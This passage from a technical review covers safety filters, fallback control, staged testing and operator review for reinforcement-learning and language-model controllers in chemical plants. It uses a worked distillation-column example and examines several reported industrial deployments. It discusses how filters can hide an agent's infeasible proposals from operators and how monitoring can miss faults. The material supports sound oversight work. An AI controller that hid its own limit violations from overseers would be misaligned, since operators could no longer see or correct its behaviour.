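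Some researchers try to avoid the explicit model. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a filter that keeps the form of an optimisation problem but learns its parameters by reinforcement learning. In benchmark tasks, this filter intervened less often than the alternatives and needed much less computation than conventional predictive filters. The paper leaves uncertain systems and tests on real equipment to future work. A plant would also need a safe place to train the filter, probably a simulator.

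All of these filters except clipping can fail to find a solution. Suppose the column's feed rises to 95 without warning while steam is at 18. F + 4S jumps to 167, and even the fastest cut in steam only lowers it to 161 after 15 minutes, so no choice of steam meets the flooding limit at the next decision. If the filter repeats the last accepted steam value, 18, the column stays flooded. The filter needs a separate rule for these cases, such as making the violation as small as possible, which here means cutting steam at the full rate. Bo and colleagues' table of safe actions wouldn't help, because it covers only states inside the invariant set.

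### Two recent tests on process equipment

Rosenthal tested a filter that blocks proposals rather than correcting them. At each decision, the filter copies the state of the simulated distillation column and runs the copy forward for 30 minutes with the proposed purity targets. It then checks nine constraints on purities, liquid levels, flows and actuators. If the run violates any of them, the filter sends the last accepted targets instead. The proposals came from a language model, but the check would work the same way for a reinforcement-learning agent.

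In the first test, the feed rose by 20% at four operating points. The filter blocked none of 120 proposals at the normal operating point, and 23 and 25 of 120 at two others, where the worst accumulated purity error fell from 11.5 to 0.77 and from 9.5 to 0.60. The typical error with the filter was about 0.5, higher than the roughly 0.38 with MPC and no language model. At the fourth point, the filter blocked the first proposal every time.

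A larger test recorded 590 interventions. In 534 of them, the column's target purity lay exactly on one of the filter's safety limits, so the slightest deviation counted as a violation. At first, even rounding errors of about 10⁻⁸ triggered the filter, so Rosenthal added a small tolerance during the evaluation. The filter also corrected 318 harmful proposals, some of which must be among the 534.

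These results favour the filter because its simulator is an exact copy of the column. A real plant's simulator would have errors, so the filter would miss some violations and block some good proposals. The filter also treats the feed as constant for the next 30 minutes, and it checks one proposal at a time, so it can miss the start of a gradual drift. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher and covers a single column.

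Durkin and colleagues correct the actions of offline agents on their simulated polymer reactor without writing down explicit limits. They train a neural network to score each action in each state, with lower scores for better actions. The network's design makes the score convex in the action, so it has no false low points, and the filter adjusts the agent's action to lower the score. They report stable control during start-up and changes of product grade, and in some cases better performance than conventional controllers. But the network learns the scores from the plant's records, so if those records contain no flooding, the filter could move the agent's action towards it.

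### Recognising unfamiliar proposals

When no adequate model exists, a program can at least raise an alarm about proposals unlike anything in the records. One test measures distance from past data, scaled by how much each setting normally varies. Suppose the column's operators ran feeds evenly spread from 70 to 85 t/h, with steam at 0.2F, give or take a standard deviation of 0.3. The distance d is then given by

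d² = ((F − 77.5)/4.33)² + ((S − 0.2F)/0.3)²

where 77.5 is the average feed and 4.33 its standard deviation.

| Proposal | Distance from the records | Result on the column |
|---|---|---|
| Feed 80, steam 16 | 0.6 | Feasible |
| Feed 100, steam 20 | 5.2 | Floods |
| Feed 90, steam 14 | 13.6 | Feasible, earns 620 |
| Feed 100, steam 15 | 17.5 | Only just feasible, earns 700 |

An alarm set at a distance of 10 would stop the two most profitable settings but miss the one that causes flooding. Lowering the threshold to 5 would stop all three. Distance measures how unusual a proposal is, and is a poor guide to whether the plant can carry it out.

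A second test compares several models trained on the same records and raises an alarm when their predictions differ. BCOOLER used such differences as a safety margin on its predictions. On the column, this test can miss the worst proposal. Every profit formula that fits the operators' records predicts a profit of 600 for a feed of 100 with steam of 20, because that setting follows the operators' rule of setting steam to 0.2 times the feed. The test therefore raises no alarm, although this setting floods the column. The predictions do differ for a feed of 100 with steam of 15, so the test raises an alarm there even though that setting is feasible.

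Some models also estimate their own uncertainty, and *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) combines such models with predictive filters. But these estimates can't account for a failure that nothing in the model's data or structure suggests.

Even with a good detector, most alarms can be false if infeasible proposals are rare. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is infeasible, and an alarm catches 90% of these but also goes off for 1% of the feasible ones. In the ten days or so that the column's agent takes to make 1,000 proposals, the alarm goes off about 11 times, and on average only one alarm in 12 is real. If twelve settings each had an independent alarm with the same false-alarm rate, there would be about 11 false alarms a day. It therefore makes more sense to use such an alarm to slow a change down or request a closer check than to shut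 the agent off.

### What silent correction hides

A filter that works well can stop the agent from improving. The filter sends feed 98.8 with steam 15.3 whether the column agent proposes feed 99.3 with steam 17.3 or feed 100 with steam 20. Both proposals earn 682, so the agent isn't trained to prefer the smaller violation. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. The agent can still learn from corrections that lead to different settings, but it doesn't learn how far its proposals were outside the limits.

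The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction. With a weight of 1, the rewards for the first and second proposals fall to 678 and 659, so the agent now gains by moving towards the feasible set. Markgraf and colleagues tested this penalty on four simulated tasks. For agents trained with advantage actor-critic, it clearly improved performance on two balancing tasks, slightly improved it on a building energy task, and slightly reduced it on a navigation task. On one of the balancing tasks, a large weight could significantly reduce performance.

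In the navigation task, the best route runs close to the obstacles. Process plants often pose a similar problem, because their most profitable settings lie on a limit. An agent that explores at random around feed 100 and steam 15 will trigger many corrections, and a large penalty will push it away from the best setting.

Another remedy is to train with the filter. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) point out in *CBF-RL* that an agent unaware of its filter can behave too conservatively. They used a barrier function during training and also rewarded safe actions. A humanoid robot trained this way could avoid obstacles and climb stairs without a filter. A plant should still keep its filter, because fouling can lower the flooding limit after training.

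An agent trained with a filter also learns the filter's mistakes. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a perfect filter as one that intervenes only when an action would take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can remain safe, and notes that a more restrictive set can reduce performance. If the column's filter has a flooding limit of 150 when the true limit is 160, an agent penalised for the filter's interventions will learn to stay below 150, and may continue to do so after someone corrects the limit.

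Operators can also be misled if their screen shows only the corrected proposal of feed 98.8 and steam 15.3, because they can reasonably assume that the agent has learned where the column floods. If somebody then enters the filter's flooding limit as 170 instead of 160, the filter will send feed 99.4 and steam 17.6, and the column will flood. Had the screen also shown the original proposal of feed 100 and steam 20, the operators could have seen long before that only the filter was preventing flooding.

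The log should contain the original proposal, the setting sent, the limit that triggered the intervention and the margin to every other limit, all of which Rosenthal's filter records. The record of triggering limits revealed the 534 cases with a purity target on a safety limit, which retraining could not have fixed. Another fault did come from the language model, which abandoned its purity target in six of ten runs. The filter limited the resulting error, but a one-line change to the model's instructions prevented the fault in ten further runs.

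A rising correction rate is a reason to investigate. If the column's filter normally changes two proposals a day and suddenly changes 30, the agent may be operating in conditions its training didn't cover, a meter may have drifted, or somebody may have entered a wrong limit. Blocking the proposals keeps the plant running while engineers find the cause.

### Returning control to the conventional controller

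When a filter finds no solution, loses its measurements or has to intervene too often, the plant can go back to its conventional controller. Wang and colleagues compared such a fallback with filters. Once the hall exceeded its temperature limit, the next action was to supply the coldest air at the highest flow. In the 50-day test, the fallback allowed about 360 violations, compared with five for the best filter. Some were severe, with about a quarter exceeding the limit by at least 7.6 °C.

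Much of this difference arose because the fallback started only after a violation, while the filter acted on a predicted one. A fallback that took over at 30 °C would have had more time to cool the hall, but it would have interrupted the agent more often. The two work better together, with the filter handling ordinary corrections and the fallback taking over when the filter fails. A plant can also repeat the checks in its own control system, as Google did in its data centres, so that a fault in the agent's software doesn't disable every check.

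The conventional controller has to be able to take over safely from any state in which the agent leaves the plant. Suppose the column is running at 100 t/h of feed and 15 t/h of steam when control returns to the operators' old rule, which sets steam at 0.2 times the feed. The rule worked for years at feeds between 70 and 85 t/h, but here it raises the steam towards 20 t/h and floods the column. The fallback must first cut the feed to 75 t/h, where the rule keeps the steam at its current 15 t/h.

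The handover can also disturb the plant. If a PID controller's sum of past errors keeps growing while the agent is running the plant, the steam valve may jump when the controller takes over. Engineers prevent this by making the inactive controller's output follow the actual valve position. They also need a rule for returning control to the agent. If the agent resumes as soon as the plant is back within its limits, it may repeat the same proposal and trigger the fallback again, so somebody should find the cause first.

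## Testing in simulation, operator review and staged release

A filter can only enforce the limits entered in it, and a missing or mistyped limit may go unnoticed until the column floods. Engineers can find many such mistakes earlier by testing the agent and its filter in stages and giving the agent a little more influence at each one. They can run both on old records, then in a simulator, then on live data without showing anyone the agent's proposals. After that, the agent can advise operators, and finally run the plant itself within narrow limits.

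### Replay on recorded plant states

In a replay, a program gives the agent recorded plant states one at a time and tests each proposal against the written limits. This takes few resources and can't harm the plant. Suppose engineers replay 1,000 states from the column's records and find 150 infeasible proposals. They can't tell from the total what to fix, so they sort the failures by kind. The counts for each kind add up to 184 because some proposals fail more than one test.

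| Kind of failure | Proposals | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Setting outside its own range | 4 | Scaling of the agent's output |
| Column floods | 38 | Training data near the flooding limit |
| Too little steam for purity | 21 | Penalty weight |
| Steam can't reach its target before the next decision | 112 | Whether training included the rate limit |
| Loop in manual, or equipment out of service | 9 | Whether the agent receives equipment status |

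Consecutive records are much alike, and 1,000 of them cover only ten days, so engineers learn more by drawing states from the whole year and adding more from start-ups, hot days and pump failures. They should count these added states separately, because otherwise the share of infeasible proposals would not reflect normal operation.

The main weakness of a replay is that the proposals never take effect. Suppose the agent always adds 2 t/h to the current feed and sets the steam to 0.2 times the new feed. The column's operators never ran a feed above 85, so the most extreme proposal in the replay is a feed of 87 with steam of 17.4. This gives an F + 4S of 156.6, so all of the year's 35,000 proposals pass. On the real column, the first proposal would raise the feed from 85 to 87, and the agent would then propose a feed of 89 with steam of 17.8. That would bring F + 4S to 160.2 and flood the column.

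Estimates of profit from old records have the same weakness. Rawat tested them by trying to rank six pricing policies from records alone, in a simulated market where a firm sets discounts and earlier discounts affect later demand. When the records came from a firm that chose every discount at random, a standard estimation method produced a ranking unrelated to the true one (correlation −0.04, where 1 means perfect agreement). The best policy spent three quarters of its time in market conditions that these records hardly covered. The correlation rose to 0.70 when the records came from a firm that had followed seven different policies over time.

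This suggests that small random changes around a plant's usual operating point won't show how an agent would perform after moving the plant away from that point. Records from shifts that ran the plant in different ways would be more useful.

### Stress tests in a simulator

Proposals take effect in a simulator, so the agent that keeps adding 2 t/h floods the simulated column at its second decision. Engineers can also simulate conditions missing from the records, such as a stuck valve or a feed meter that fails while the column is close to its purity limit.

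CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends starting such tests on simple set-ups, where engineers can repeat them quickly, and then moving to realistic ones with hardware in the loop, which means connecting real control hardware to a simulated process. Tests on the production system come only after that. Nine government agencies from seven countries wrote this guidance for operators of critical infrastructure, and they use "operational technology" to mean the systems that monitor and control physical equipment.

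Hardware-in-the-loop testing can uncover faults in the connection between the agent and the control system. If the agent sends steam flow in tonnes per hour and the control system expects kilograms per hour, a sensible proposal of 14 t/h becomes 14 kg/h. The agent may also take so long to calculate that its proposal arrives after conditions in the plant have changed.

How much a test run without failures shows depends on the number of tests. If an agent passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 200 such tests, the rate could be as high as 1.5%, or more than one infeasible proposal a day for an agent that makes 96 proposals a day. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 tests without a failure. The result applies only to conditions like the ones they tested.

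An average failure rate can also hide a serious fault. If the agent fails none of 900 tests under normal conditions and 30 of 100 with a broken feed meter, its overall failure rate is only 3%, but the engineers need to know that it can't reliably run the column without that meter.

### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the agent receives live measurements and makes proposals on schedule, but a program only logs the proposals, without showing them to operators. The agent now has to cope with missing readings, delays and maintenance work. Suppose the column is running at a feed of 85 with steam of 16 when a technician isolates the steam meter for an hour to calibrate it. The meter reads zero, and the agent proposes steam of 20, which would flood the column. Engineers often remove such hours when they clean records for training, so a replay may not have included one.

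Because operators don't see the proposals, engineers can also compare the agent's choices with the operators' independent ones. If the agent proposed a feed of 92 all day and the operators stayed at 80, someone can ask them why. They might say that a downstream tank was nearly full, a limit no one had written down.

During a shadow test, the operators' settings still determine what happens next, so the test can't reveal drift any better than a replay can. It also covers only the conditions that occur while it runs, so a month-long test in spring can't show whether the agent respects the cooling-water limits in August.

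### Advisory mode and the meaning of a refusal

In advisory mode, operators see each proposal and decide what to enter. The column's agent makes 672 proposals a week. Suppose the operators respond as follows:

| Response | Proposals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entered unchanged | 430 | 64% |
| Changed, then entered | 120 | 18% |
| Refused | 82 | 12% |
| No response | 40 | 6% |

The acceptance rate is 64% if it counts only the proposals that operators accepted unchanged, and 82% if it also counts those they changed. Engineers should decide which definition to use before the trial, because afterwards people will be tempted to quote the higher figure.

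Engineers should measure the share of infeasible proposals separately, before any filter corrects them. Suppose a later analysis finds that 20 of the week's 672 proposals broke a written limit, and that operators refused 12 of these and entered the other 8. The 8 they entered would be the week's most urgent finding. The operators would have caught 60% of the infeasible proposals, but only 15% of their refusals would have involved one.

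The size and direction of the operators' changes are also worth recording. If the agent proposes steam of 14 and operators always enter about 14.5, they probably want a margin or know that the meter reads high. If they raise it by 0.5 half the time and lower it by 0.5 the other half, the average change is zero and habit is a more likely explanation.

A refusal can mean several different things, and the pattern across many refusals helps to tell them apart.

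| Pattern | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal breaks a written limit | Infeasible proposal that the automatic check missed | Repair the check |
| All shifts refuse under the same plant conditions | Missing constraint | Ask the operators and write it down |
| Refusals depend on who is on shift | Distrust or personal preference | Go through examples with the operators |
| Refusals and missing responses rise during alarms | Lack of time | Send fewer proposals |

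Suppose 50 of the 82 refusals came when a downstream unit was running at half load, and operators on every shift made them. The column could have made the product, but the plant had nowhere to send it. Once engineers add the downstream unit's capacity to the list of limits, the number of infeasible proposals rises from 20 to 70, or from 3% to 10%, although the agent hasn't changed. The operators now appear to have caught 62 of 70 instead of 12 of 20. The share of infeasible proposals therefore means little without the list of limits used to calculate it.

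Screen design can distort these measures, since operators will accept more proposals if accepting takes one click and refusing means filling in a form. A short list of reasons for refusing, with space for a comment, is probably the most that anyone will complete during a shift. An operator's distrust of a proposal shouldn't count as a mistake by default, since the operator may hear a pump straining before any sensor registers it.

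### Six months of operator review at ENEOS

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, went through several of these stages before letting a reinforcement-learning controller run part of a plant. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports on a talk by ENEOS Materials manager Yoshiro Sakura at a customer conference held by Yokogawa, which supplied the system and sponsored the article.

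The controller runs a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber. Operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. ENEOS chose this column because conventional control hadn't fully solved the problem, and it didn't change control loops that already worked well.

The team built a dynamic simulator from plant data and trained the agent on it. Engineers then reviewed the agent's behaviour and retrained it if they found the behaviour hard to explain or saw no clear energy saving. For the next six months, operators reviewed the agent's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. When the agent took direct control, rule-based limits restricted its actions. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the agent off.

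From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the agent ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification. It kept working through the next year, although temperatures differed by about 40 °C between seasons and the feed varied from day to day. ENEOS says that the column used about 40% less steam than under manual control, and that the agent has now run for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

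The four years without a problem are the most convincing part of this account, because a company is unlikely to keep a controller that regularly spoils its product. Occasional failures are still possible, however. By the same rule as for simulator tests, 35 days without a takeover are compatible with an average of one every 12 days, and four years without a problem are compatible with an average of one every 16 months.

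The steam saving is harder to judge because the article doesn't explain how ENEOS allowed for changes in feed and weather, and it compares the agent only with manual operation. Rawat finds that carefully measured gains over well-tuned existing systems are typically 1 or 2%. Much of the 40% may therefore reflect the extra steam operators use to keep a comfortable margin when they adjust valves by hand. MPC might also have saved much of that steam.

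The article also doesn't report how many recommendations the operators refused during the six months, or how often the rule-based limits changed a setting afterwards. The 35-day run shows that the agent and its limits together could keep the column running, but not how many of the agent's own proposals were feasible.

Rawat suggests that a credible account of a deployment should document what the agent controlled, how it reached production, what safeguards it had and how its effect was measured. The ENEOS account covers the first three fairly well and the fourth poorly. Rawat's table of confirmed deployments contains no chemical plant, but that isn't evidence against ENEOS, since the survey is for economists and Rawat may not have considered it.

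Yokogawa has also installed several agents at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, in a unit that uses an amine solution to remove acidic gases from natural gas. According to Engineer Live's *AI agency*, engineers first checked in a detailed simulator how the agents behaved near their limits, then introduced them one subsection at a time, with the plant's interlocks intact. The article reports that amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15% and electricity use by about 5%.

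These are company claims, and the article calls the results preliminary. It names no comparison period and doesn't mention a stage in which operators reviewed recommendations. It also gives no test results for its claim that the agents can adapt to scenarios outside their training, which is the claim most relevant to infeasible proposals.

### Google's narrow start in closed loop

Advisory mode can fail because it makes too much work for operators. In 2016, Google and DeepMind introduced a system that recommended cooling settings to the operators of Google's data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that operators learned from it, for example to spread the cooling load over more machines. But they also said that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system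 could work without manual entry.

ENEOS's operators were already adjusting their two valves every 15 minutes, so entering recommended values probably added little work. At Google, the recommendations apparently added to operators' existing work. The direct-control version, which Google announced in August 2018 after about nine months of use, makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day. Entering that many by hand would be impractical.

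Google restricted the new system to a narrower operating range than it might have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result. The column shows how large that loss of savings can be. Suppose the agent starts with a feed of 75 to 85 and steam of 14 to 17. Every combination in these ranges is feasible, because F + 4S is at most 153 and purity requires at most 12.75 t/h of steam.

| Permitted range | Best setting | Profit per decision |
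|---|---|---|
| Operators' old rule | Feed 85, steam 17 | 510 |
| Feed 75 to 85, steam 14 to 17 | Feed 85, steam 14 | 570 |
| Feed 60 to 90, steam 13.5 to 17.5 | Feed 90, steam 13.5 | 630 |
| Whole feasible set | Feed 100, steam 15 | 700 |

The first box allows less than a third of the possible gain over the operators' best setting, but within it even a badly trained agent can't flood the column or spoil the product, at least until fouling lowers the flooding limit below 153.

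The box can also make a bad agent look good. If the agent repeatedly proposes a feed of 100 with steam of 8, clipping changes this to a feed of 85 with steam of 14, which happens to be the best setting in the box. The column runs well, and somebody may conclude that the agent is ready for a wider range. Engineers should read the agent's original proposals before widening its range, because they show what it will do when the limits are relaxed.

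They also need a rule for going back to an earlier stage. CISA advises plants to set thresholds at which they return to conventional automation, but its advice on testing and fallback contains no figures, so each plant must choose its own. The column's engineers might widen the range after four weeks in which the filter changed fewer than 1% of proposals, and narrow it again after any day in which the filter changed more than five.

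Gamble and Gao report that the energy saving grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. Google compared energy use per unit of cooling with its level before the system took control. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the BCOOLER tests, which alternated daily between BCOOLER and a conventional controller, because changes in weather or equipment could have caused part of the difference.

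This may not have been reinforcement learning. Rawat declines to count it unless a public first-hand source shows that a reinforcement-learning controller, rather than predictive control, ran the cooling. Gamble and Gao never use the term, but the method they describe is close to BCOOLER's, which Rawat does count. The uncertainty affects claims about what reinforcement learning has achieved, but hardly affects the lessons about operator effort and narrow ranges, which apply to either kind of controller.

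### How well operators catch bad proposals

CISA advises plants to limit AI control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Catching a bad proposal depends partly on having time to review it. The column's agent makes 32 proposals in an eight-hour shift, and spending two minutes on each would take just over an hour. An agent like BCOOLER, with twelve settings every five minutes, would present 1,152 values in the same shift, and an operator would approve most of them unread.

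*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of how such support affects people in a simulated control room. Forty-seven graduate students of chemical engineering ran a simulated formaldehyde plant through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes each. When equipment failed, such as the automatic pressure control of a methanol tank, the students had to bring the plant back to normal.

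Both groups had written procedures on screen, and one also had a box showing the likely cause and the steps to take, with an exact controller setting from a reinforcement-learning agent.

| Measure | Group with AI support, compared with the other group |
|---|---|
| Time to react and to recover | Shorter |
| Accuracy against the written procedure | Higher |
| Number of alarms | Lower |
| Reported workload | Lower |
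| Situational awareness | Lower |
| Final outcome, such as a shutdown or overheating | About the same |

Situational awareness means understanding what the plant is doing and will do next. According to the paper's abstract, the support increased it, but the comparison between the groups showed the opposite. The support helped least in the scenario with an overflow of alarms, when the students were busiest. In that scenario, the supported group became less accurate, reported more workload and strayed further from the suggested settings.

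The results need some caution. The participants were students in short sessions, and the printed group sizes, 23 and 25, add up to 48 instead of 47. The statistically significant results that Abbas and colleagues list are correlations across participants, not differences between the groups.

For infeasible proposals, the larger problem is that the experiment treated the agent's suggestion as correct and counted any departure from it as error. In a real plant, an operator might depart from the suggestion to avoid flooding a column. The experiment can't show how many bad suggestions people would catch, though the lower awareness suggests they would catch fewer.

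A plant can use a training simulator to test whether operators catch infeasible proposals. Engineers could mix 10 infeasible proposals in among 200 and count how many the operators refuse. Asking operators how much they trust the agent is no substitute for this test. One student ignored the AI's suggestions and failed the task, yet gave it a higher trust score than a student who had followed them and recovered faster.

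The longer an agent performs well, the harder it becomes for operators to stay alert. If one proposal in 100 is infeasible, an operator of the column sees an infeasible one about every three shifts and otherwise finds that accepting was right. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can also erode the manual skills operators need when it fails. CISA recommends training operators to check AI output against evidence such as other sensors and their own senses. On the column, they could check the pressure difference across the trays, which rises as the column approaches flooding.

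Explanations may help operators, but the evidence is limited. In the control-room experiment, students who found the suggestions easier to understand also had better situational awareness. This could mean that explanations help, or that attentive students understand more. CISA calls it an open question whether current explanation tools are good enough for industrial control.

The distance to each limit is probably the most useful explanation for catching an infeasible proposal. For a feed of 90 with steam of 14, the screen could show 0.5 t/h of steam to spare for purity and 14 t/h to spare on F + 4S. An operator who knows that the trays are dirty can then see which margins to question. A list of the sensors that most influenced the agent wouldn't show this.

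Abbas and colleagues also built a check into the display to keep bad values away from busy operators. A second model, based on expert knowledge, calculates a range for each setting, and the screen shows the agent's exact value only if it lies within that range. Otherwise, the operator sees only the range. If the second model calculated a range of 13 to 16 for the column's steam and the agent proposed 19, the screen would show 13 to 16.

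### What an absence of reported incidents can show

The accounts of ENEOS, Google and Fadhili describe no accident, shutdown or spoiled product resulting from an infeasible proposal. This is some evidence that a learned controller can run for years without an obvious disaster if it has narrow limits, working interlocks and operators who can switch it off. It is weak evidence about the proposals themselves, because a filter that blocks a dangerous setting also prevents the incident that would have revealed it.

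All three accounts come from companies that run or sell these systems, and they have little reason to publish failures. Plants that abandoned a trial after a bad month are even less likely to present at a supplier's conference. With so few controllers described in public, a problem that affects one plant in ten could easily be absent from all of them.

Plant staff may also fail to connect an incident to the agent. If the column floods after the agent raises the steam, the control system records a set-point change and a high pressure difference, and investigators may blame dirty trays. CISA recommends logging AI decisions under an identity separate from ordinary user and machine identities, so that investigators can trace them. It also says vendors should tell customers when they find signs that a system can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. If plants require such notice in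 their contracts, they could learn of an infeasible proposal at another site before their own agent makes the same one.
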